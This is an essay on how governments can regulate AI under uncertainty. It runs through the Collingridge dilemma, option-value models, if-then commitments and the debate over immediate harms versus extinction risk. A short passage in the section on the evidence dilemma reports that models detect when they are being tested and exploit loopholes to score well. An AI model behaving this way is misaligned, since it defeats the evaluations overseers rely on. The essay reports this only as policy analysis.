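Nobody knows what a young technology will do to society, and by the time its effects are plain, it is hard to change. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes Collingridge as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

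*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review essay, explains why a technology's effects become known late. Engineers are still altering the technology early on, and its effects only show once companies have turned it into products and many people rely on them. The same process entrenches the technology, as investment, habits, law and interests grow around it and make it hard to change. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of chatbots in secondary schools. Once schools use them widely, it may be impossible to withdraw them, even if they turn out to harm learning.

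In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) advised people to keep the ability to change course and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and reversing it is inexpensive. In his case studies, he traced the loss of control to entrenchment, competition, long lead times and large scale.

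By this standard, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers has made a better decision than one that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The first company can withdraw its model overnight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can recall published weights, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily. Similarly, a law that expires after three years unless legislators renew it is easier to correct than one that stays in force until they repeal it.

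Later writers have often repeated Collingridge's dilemma but ignored his remedy. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that scholars of responsible innovation frequently cite him but seldom engage with his arguments in depth. Thierer, a critic of pre-emptive regulation, thinks the dilemma implies that governments should control technologies while they are young (*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). Collingridge's advice was milder. He favored small, reversible steps, which let a technology spread while people watch what happens.

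His remedy has a gap, because people can only learn from mistakes they survive, and those most worried about advanced AI fear a first mistake that nobody could correct. By Collingridge's criteria, that is a reason to hold off until someone finds a way to make the step reversible.

### Which work can wait?

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord asked how the value of an hour's work to reduce existential risk depends on when someone does it, and tried to work out which kinds of early effort go to waste.

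The case for waiting rests on what Ord called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safe and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. This is the best argument for those who favour rapid deployment because they expect safety problems to become easier.

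Other work loses value if people put it off. Changing direction helps more the earlier it happens. People who gain skills and political influence early can use them for longer. Money invested at a return of a few percent a year can buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can increase the available labour much faster, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. People and money also stay useful if the danger takes an unexpected form, because they can be redirected to whichever problem turns out to matter.

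Lead time is a further reason to start early. No matter how many builders work on a skyscraper, they can't begin the tenth floor before they finish the ninth. If safety research requires a long series of steps, a large budget in the final two years can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this point, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most. Treaties and inspection agencies may well take longer.

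Ord advised spending about a decade mostly on building capacity and finding the right direction, and leaving most research on specific dangers until later. He made an exception for research that would show whether a risk was credible or persuade academics to take it seriously. His plan relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave AI a 50% chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. The leading researchers' median date for the same chance was 2050. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away.

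That decade is now over. Even if the old survey was right, 14 to 24 years remain, and some people think the time is much shorter. Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. The argument that supported delay in 2014 therefore supports direct research now, at least for anyone who takes these dates seriously.

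A reader of Ord's essay gave another argument for early research. Suppose AI might become dangerous in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after year 20. Research done now would matter most if the danger came early, because there would be little other work to draw on. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can predict the date precisely and that people should plan a portfolio of work to suit that uncertainty.

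Laws can entrench mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in AI have increasingly come from methods that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power to work out each answer. A law that identified dangerous models only by the size of their initial training run would miss some of these gains. Legislators might take years to fix it, and companies would meanwhile spend money complying with a rule that gave little protection.

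The lack of a law can also become entrenched, because an industry that grows without rules gains money and allies to resist them. In early 2026 Google and Meta launched a $10 million political fund to back "pragmatic" candidates for California's legislature, according to *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer. So a legislature that waits may understand AI better but have less power to regulate it.

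### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle, the best-known rule for acting under uncertainty, has two very different versions. Under the weak version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted this version for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. It removes one argument for inaction but does not specify which measures to take.

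The strong version forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter came close to this when it called for protocols that would make advanced AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) quotes the passage in full.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong version is paralysing because it forbids inaction as well as action. Every option carries some risk, so none can meet a demand for proof of safety. For example, if a regulator bans an AI system that designs medicines until someone proves it safe, patients may die for lack of those medicines, so the principle forbids the ban too.

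Defenders can narrow the principle to irreversible catastrophes. Delaying a useful technology by a few years can lead to many deaths, but humanity would usually recover. This version is less paralysing, but it still needs a threshold for how likely a catastrophe must be, or it is open to Pascal's mugging.

Early caution needs only the weak version, which requires measures to be cost-effective but doesn't settle which ones are. That is the hardest part, because to judge whether a delay is cost-effective, a government has to know what it gains by waiting.

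### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out a way to value the gain from waiting. Suppose a government is deciding whether to develop a wild valley. If it preserves the valley this year, it can still develop it next year, but if it develops the valley now, it can't get the wilderness back. Developing now therefore has an extra drawback, because the government loses the chance to use whatever it learns in the meantime. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value.

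Even a government that is indifferent to risk and cares only about average results should take option value into account. Henry showed that decision-makers who plan as if the average outcome were certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

Suppose, for example, that full deployment of a new AI system earns society 10 units in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case full deployment also causes a loss of 200 units, whichever period it starts in.

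| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | No gain and no loss | 0 |
| Deploy fully now | 10 + 10 − (10% of 200) | 0 |
| Wait one period for a perfect test | 90% of 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period for a test that catches half of dangerous systems | Deployment after an all-clear loses about 0.5 on average, so the government never deploys | 0 |
| Run a 5% trial that reveals the truth, then decide | 0.5 − 1 + (90% of 10) | 8.5 |

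Using the perfect test means giving up a period of benefits, but it removes the danger. The weaker test is worth nothing. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The test catches 50 of the dangerous ones, so 950 systems pass and about 5.3% of those are still dangerous. Deploying one of them for the remaining period brings a benefit of 10 and a loss of 10.5 on average, so the government would do better to leave it switched off, which it could have done without the test. A test has to catch about 53% of dangerous systems before it is worth anything, and one that catches 90% is worth 7.1.

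The trial yields a benefit of 0.5 because it runs at a twentieth of full scale. It also carries a 10% chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 1, but the government learns from it whether to go ahead. The trial is worthwhile only because harm is proportional to scale. If even a small trial of a dangerous system could cause the full loss, perhaps because the system could copy itself elsewhere, the trial would be worth −10.5, and never deploying would be better.

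Waiting can also be worthwhile without any test if people use the time to prepare. Suppose they build defences that cut the possible loss from 200 to 50. Deployment in the second period is then worth 5, although nobody has learned whether the system is dangerous. In this example, waiting helps only if people learn or prepare, because a government that waits one period, does neither and then deploys faces the original danger with half the benefits, which is worth −10.

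The result depends on the probability of danger. At 5%, immediate deployment would be worth 10 and waiting for the perfect test 9.5, so deploying immediately would be better. At 20%, immediate deployment would be worth −20, so refusing to deploy would be better even if nobody learned anything more.

### How society learns about harm

In the example, the test and the trial reveal the danger in different ways. Economists who study AI disagree about which is more realistic, so they give different advice on how fast to adopt AI.

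Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a new technology's risk as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back, and the damage there continues. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so in the model it is best to start with the sectors where the new technology could do the least harm and extend it as confidence grows.

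Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and assumes that, if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The example also assumes that half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back, and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

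If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower partly because the harm the technology can do grows along with its abilities. Fast growth also puts more of the benefits far in the future, where a short delay makes little difference to the total. When the damage is smaller than what a sector produces with the technology, faster growth speeds up adoption instead. The 40- and 60-year figures depend on damages that nobody has measured, so the direction of these results is more informative than the figures themselves.

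In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. Taxes that differ by sector would fix both problems, but they require detailed knowledge of the harms. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let firms in other sectors decide for themselves.

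Gans calls this kind of knowledge "lab learning" and doubts that it is enough. In his two-period model, people discover harm only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 in each period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 100 in each. With a 15% chance of harm, the expected damage is 15 per period, which exceeds the benefit, so a government that could never learn more would reject AI.

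If full adoption can be reversed and would reveal whether AI is safe, the same government should go ahead. It expects to lose 5 in the first period, but there is an 85% chance that AI proves safe and earns another 10 in the second. That chance is worth 8.5, so the government expects to come out 3.5 ahead before any discount for the delay. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic government should hold back a little, while a mildly pessimistic one may still gain from a limited rollout.

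Gans's best point concerns harms that depend on how people respond. Researchers can check in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but they can't easily find out there what happens to education when every pupil has one. AI might at first make pupils harder to assess, then later give them personal tuition whose benefits outweigh that harm. A regulator that saw only the first effect might hold back a useful technology.

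Both models assume the government sees everything there is to learn. In practice, AI companies often learn about their systems first and may prefer not to share bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator should do when it can't tell what a company will discover, or how soon. They recommend a fixed fee for taking part, no extra tax on each further step of research, and a hard limit.

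Below the limit, the company can still react to bad news. It is keener on the technology than the regulator is, so any news bad enough to make it stop would make the regulator stop too. The limit addresses what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which a company is always just hopeful enough to take another step, although the regulator would stop if it knew the same facts. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research can't reliably prevent this, and in the worst case the losses are unbounded. If the regulator also learns, it can adjust the limit, which gives it a reason to employ its own experts.

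Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by waiting with learning by doing. They recommend a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. This cap gives the best worst-case guarantee of the policies they consider, whatever the company learns and however far its interests differ from society's. Among the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would always have reason to carry through later. Scaling up slowly also helps if it gives people time to develop safeguards. The model doesn't include a specific level for the cap or a way to enforce it.

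In June 2026, they judged the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause premature. They wrote that more powerful systems had caused no significant harm since then and that building them had taught people a great deal. The second point is good, but the first is weaker because a good result does not show that the bet was wise. In the worked example, immediate deployment turns out well nine times in ten and is still worth nothing on average.

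Each model suits some dangers better than others. The faults of biased hiring software often show up in use, as Gans assumes, but rejected applicants are harmed in the process, which is a reason to begin with a small trial. Simulations like those of the UK's AI Security Institute show whether an AI system can break into networks, so a government can learn about this ability without exposing anyone to harm. Loss of control fits the models least well. Years without an incident are little evidence about systems that nobody has built yet, and a small trial is safe only if it can do only a small amount of harm. For this danger, the case for early caution depends most heavily on laboratory tests.

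### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies Collingridge's problem to AI and calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures if they act too early, but they may leave society unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

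The dilemma is worse for dangers that depend on future AI abilities, because researchers have to rely on modelling, theory and controlled laboratory studies. Researchers now have robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's role in cybersecurity problems.

The International AI Safety Report shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. The 2026 edition appeared in February and drew on work published before December 2025. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR's figure for the Mythos preview was 3.1 hours.

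Testing before release has also become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they find loopholes that let them score well without doing what the test was meant to measure. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed. In the worked example, a perfect test was worth 9 and a test that missed half of the dangerous systems was worth nothing. A government that delays AI to test it should spend heavily on improving the tests, or the delay may achieve very little.

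### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific precaution if a given warning sign appears. A company might promise that if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until safeguards block such help. In a foreword to the 2026 report, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists these commitments among practical ways to make severe failures less likely.

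Such a promise lets people cooperate without agreeing on how likely the danger is. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept a strict rule because they don't expect it to apply for a long time, while someone who expects dangerous AI next year gets a rule that is ready when they need it. Both also have to say in advance what evidence would change their minds, which makes that evidence harder to dismiss when it arrives.

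The wording of the "if" in an if-then commitment determines who has to prove what. A company could promise to act once tests show that a model is dangerous, or once they fail to show that it is safe. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards and still released the models. This resembles the strong precautionary principle, but it avoids paralysis because it deals with one specific hazard and the safeguards were affordable.

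Like any later checkpoint, an if-then commitment works only if someone has already prepared the test. The safeguard must also be ready in time. If it takes three years to develop, a company that starts when the warning arrives will have to stop for three years or break its promise. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their strongest models in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues note that most such efforts remain voluntary. A company is most likely to break a voluntary promise when keeping it would mean losing business to a rival.

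### Is gathering evidence first too slow?

In early 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of advanced AI. He proposed that governments first pass laws requiring AI companies to be open about risks, then use what they learn to write stricter rules. He feared that detailed rules written too soon could become "safety theater", and legislators find it hard to undo laws they have passed.

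Shakeel Hashim of Transformer replied that the plan doesn't fit Amodei's own timetable, in which "powerful AI" might be only one or two years away. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but California didn't pass SB 53, a fairly mild transparency law, until September 2025. Since that took almost three years, Hashim saw no reason to expect binding rules in less than one. He also thought such timid proposals made it easier to dismiss the warnings as hype.

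The objection is a strong argument against passing the laws one after the other, but not against gathering evidence. A legislature could pass the binding rule now and have it take effect only when test results cross a threshold. The three years of legislative work would then come before the warning instead of after it. Legislators would have to choose the threshold while they still know little, so they would also need to let a regulator adjust it.

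Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a more radical objection. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim the figure is precise. He also expects the most basic disagreements about AI safety to last until it is too late to change course. If he is right, policymakers can't rely on any threshold for a timely warning. He therefore wants a pause in AI development now.

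A pause makes sense at odds anywhere near 50%, even if nobody learns anything during it, just as refusing to deploy was the better choice in the worked example once the danger reached 20%. But that reasoning depends on an estimate far above what most surveyed experts give. It also leaves open when the pause could end. Unless researchers used the time to make advanced AI safer or to find better tests, people would face the same danger when development resumed.

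## The case for putting immediate harms first, and the charge of distraction

People who would deal with immediate harms first don't have to decide how long to wait for evidence, because courts and regulators have already documented how AI systems now in use harm people. On this view, a government with too few officials should assign them to those harms first.

Putting immediate harms first has practical advantages, even if long-term dangers are real. The harms are certain, investigators can name the victims, the law often provides a remedy, and officials can check afterwards whether it worked.

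### Harms with known victims

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a program called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. For almost two years the program's fraud accusations received little or no human review. The agency later re-examined about 22,000 of these cases and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. In total the program falsely accused around 40,000 people, and the state seized wages and tax refunds from many of them. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was much simpler than a modern AI model, so even a crude system can do damage on this scale when people barely check its decisions.

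Deepfakes have made an old kind of fraud more convincing. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call in which the company's finance chief and several colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers to the fraudsters, worth about $25 million.

In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations. She alleged that Earnest had never tested its AI lending model for discrimination, and that one of the model's inputs, the loan default rate at an applicant's college, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models and report to the state.

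The Massachusetts case has all four advantages. The attorney general relied on consumer protection and fair lending laws that predated the model, and nobody had to predict what future AI might do. If the company changes the model, an auditor can rerun the old applications to see whether the gap has closed. Long-term safety researchers can't run a comparable check, because nobody has measured how much their work lowers the risk of catastrophe.

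Michigan's example is less encouraging, because many people who were falsely accused there waited about seven years for a settlement. A legal remedy may help little if claimants can't afford lawyers and the agency that harmed them fights the case, which is a good argument for spending more on enforcement. But the false accusations began in 2013, before extinction from AI was a prominent public issue, so distraction can't explain why officials let them continue.

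### Who gets to define the risk

Many people who put immediate harms first also argue that defining the main risk is a form of power, because it influences whom governments listen to and what they regulate. If the main danger is a future machine that escapes control, the obvious experts are the people who build such machines, whereas the experts on an unfair benefits system include the people who claim benefits.

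Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, objected to such talk on two grounds. It argued that describing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The editorial called on governments to consult researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, complained that the journal had dismissed the danger without engaging with it.

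The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. Their complaint, as the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) summarise it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, is that talk about speculative future abilities draws attention away from demonstrated harms and suits technology companies.

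The computer scientist Timnit Gebru puts more weight on motive. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2023 she questioned the credibility of people who had invested heavily in AI companies, praised the technology's potential and then warned of its dangers. She repeated the charge in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview after she won a Right Livelihood Award. In her view, executives market faulty systems as "all-knowing" and lobby to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

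Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out the harms of data centres and AI weapons. Marcetic, in Jacobin, argues that exaggerating AI's capabilities is itself harmful, because it leads people to use AI in hospitals and wars before it is ready and makes those who don't understand it more likely to accept its mistakes.

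The most developed version of the distraction charge comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. In the group's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but think companies find extinction a convenient subject. If AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Either way, companies lose nothing in the near term, whereas a rule about discrimination or energy use costs them money now.

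They also describe how concern about extinction reached the US Senate. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with roots in effective altruism, ran a fellowship that placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy through a series of forums in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence of access, but we can't tell from it whether the senators would have given more time to immediate harms without the fellowship.

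The claim about business interests is harder to defend. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk partly because it could burden the state's AI companies, so measures against long-term dangers can also cost companies money. Some companies may gain from talk of extinction, but others evidently expect to gain from ending it, since executives have used the distraction claim themselves. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential threats at the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

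The argument about expertise has held up better. Ball complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists covering the warnings of September 2026 seldom asked what qualified the people giving them. Someone who trains AI models knows a lot about how they behave but may know little about how governments, armies and labour markets would respond, and a forecast of extinction depends on both. Still, many of those who worry about extinction are academics with no stake in an AI company. Ordinary people also don't seem to defer to executives. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults published on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

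### Objections to the arithmetic of the far future

Some critics object more to longtermism than to the industry. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, focuses on discounting, which means giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. Governments discount because money now is worth more than money later, and because a predicted effect may never occur. CEPS argues that longtermists in effect set the discount rate at zero, so the huge number of people who might live in the far future outweighs everyone alive today. In its view, this leaves policymakers with survival as their only goal, which they can't weigh against education, work or healthy ecosystems. It says they also overlook other threats to survival, such as climate change and pandemics, which AI might help to reduce.

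Discounting matters more the later the danger arrives. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm a century away counts for about 5% of the same harm today, while one ten years away still counts for about 74%. Discounting is therefore a serious objection to spending a lot to guard against a superintelligence that might appear in 2125, but it makes little difference if the feared catastrophe is in the 2030s.

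Loi and colleagues object that the arithmetic can't accommodate rights. If a policy has even a 1% chance of affecting a practically endless series of future generations, no benefit to people alive today can outweigh it. People whose rights an algorithm violates can then always expect to be given lower priority. Loi and colleagues accept that work on accountability and work on long-term safety could help each other in theory, but they think this can't happen in practice while one side uses a method that lets preventing extinction override everything else.

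This is a powerful objection to putting long-term safety first, but a much weaker one to giving it some priority, because the case for some priority holds even if only people alive today count.

Another argument in the position paper should trouble advocates of long-term safety more. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, a weaker democracy could fail to cooperate with other countries, and countries that can't cooperate may be unable to deal with an existential threat. Loi and colleagues consider this path about as plausible as one in which AI pursues the wrong goals. They suspect that researchers neglect it because it is harder to model, though they admit that this needs empirical study. The path resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, so it gives even longtermists a reason to support some spending on immediate harms.

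"Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school told Mills in November 2026, but he has a thousand other worries about things that are already going to happen. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he fears that a panic about everyone dying will leave no room to discuss this. Mollick makes no accusation about motives or methods. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is harsher, arguing in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made AI's real risks worse.

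### The reply from severity

Price and Connelly (2023) answered the *Nature* editorial in *Nature and the Machines* a month after it appeared. They called it a serious failure of judgement because the editors had not considered what would happen if they were wrong. Price also argued in *Big bang, low bar* that dismissing a real threat to everyone alive is a much worse error than heeding a false one.

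The reply is stronger because nobody could put things right after an existential catastrophe, whereas a society that has treated people badly still has courts and voters who can correct some of the harm. Michigan could pay compensation, Earnest can change its model, and Massachusetts can bring another case if the changes don't work. Some of the damage is still permanent for the people involved, since a settlement doesn't give back seven years or a home lost in the meantime.

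A minister deciding where to spend the next million pounds needs to consider what the money would achieve as well as how severe each harm is. Investigators might use it to reverse 1,000 wrongful decisions, while a safety project that achieves nothing has no value, however severe the danger. The ability to check results therefore counts in favour of dealing with immediate harms.

Judging work by its visible results can mislead, because a successful investigator can list the people who got their money back, while a researcher who prevents a catastrophe has no victims to count. A treasury that pays only for results it can see will therefore neglect prevention even when it works. In other fields, such as flood defence and pandemic planning, governments fund some work whose success they may never be able to demonstrate.

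### The distraction claim step by step

The reply from severity doesn't answer the distraction claim, because even a real danger could take attention away from other problems. Swoboda and colleagues set the claim out as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate the public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
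- AI companies steer the discussion toward future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their bills on AI that doesn't exist yet.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract people.

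Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that worry about extinction caused the investment. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it excited investors and also made more people worry about extinction. Even if the worry did cause the investment, the money could pay for work on both immediate harms and long-term risks.

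Swoboda and colleagues attribute executives' prominence to wealth and power, which also made executives influential in other industries. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Executives who resist regulation can delay action on present harms, but executives were doing this long before anyone worried about superintelligence.

There is less evidence on how companies steer discussion. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That year, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to a regulator that the company's staff agreements stopped employees from raising safety risks with the authorities. Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies respond to immediate harms and don't simply advertise future ones. But these are only two incidents, and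 a fair test would require counting what companies tell legislators over several years.

Politicians have also acted on present problems. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the year he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. A year after the veto, Newsom signed the transparency law SB 53, so California has legislated on both present harms and catastrophic risk.

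Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about current bias might want developers to remove prejudiced and abusive text from their training data, which may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

Their argument, like much of this debate, does not address whether attention to immediate harms, if it grew after the extinction warnings of 2023, would have grown even more without them. Answering that requires comparing people who encountered the warnings with similar people who did not.

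### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi made that comparison in three online experiments in 2024. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't later present a favourable result as the one they had expected. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

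The researchers assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the topic would differ between groups but the quality of the writing would not.

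Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised after Study 1 that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. In Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact, and in Study 3 they asked all three questions.

The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. The last column is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

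| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
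| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the distraction claim were true of individual readers, they should also have made immediate harms seem less serious. In nine of the ten rows they did not, and in Study 1 concern about immediate harms also rose.

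The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, where people who had read about existential threats thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. The result easily passed the usual significance threshold before the correction and narrowly missed it afterwards. One plausible explanation is that a harm such as a biased hiring decision looks smaller to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. Study 3 was larger and found no such effect, which suggests that chance produced the earlier result. But it was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Even if the drop was real, it was less than a twentieth of the scale.

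Across all the groups in Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds about the same. This is strange if they were thinking of literal human extinction, and it suggests that a ten-point scale doesn't capture very large differences in severity.

The experiments have limits that matter for the distraction claim. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from following months of news coverage. They could also rate every harm as serious, because a high score for one didn't limit the score for another. Most importantly, the control group read nothing, so the people who read about extinction didn't miss any articles about bias. In a newspaper, a front-page story about extinction takes space that an article about benefit fraud might have had. Hoes and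 Gilardi tested only whether a warning changes readers' minds, so their results don't show whether it changes what editors print.

### After the warnings of September 2026

Two years later, Americans encountered far more than five headlines about extinction. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was gambling with people's lives. More researchers gave warnings over the following week, including one who had just left Google DeepMind (Wright, 2026, *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*).

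By the end of the month, 73% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about future AI threatening human survival. But 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed since March. The question about people and agents doesn't separate immediate from long-term dangers, because someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe. But the answers suggest that weeks of warnings about runaway AI had not made it most people's main concern.

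Worry about jobs has also persisted. In March, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to cut American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the middle of the September alarm, found that Americans were hopeful about scientific advances but concerned that AI might take jobs. In October, a Chapman University survey found that people feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

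YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans about several of these worries. Compared with March 2025, more feared that AI would end the human race and slightly more were very concerned about particular effects of AI on society, but fewer expected it to reduce jobs in their own industry.

These polls cannot show what people would have thought if nobody had talked about extinction. But so far they seem to contradict Mollick's fear that the public would be unable to think about anything else. He may still be right about journalists and politicians, who have to choose a few subjects from many.

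### Searches, followers and grants

The most detailed figures on public debate and funding are from 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely on data that Grunewald collected after that spring's warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Google searches for algorithmic bias and for several leading critics of AI's present harms were more common after the warnings than before. Some of those critics gained Twitter followers faster, too.

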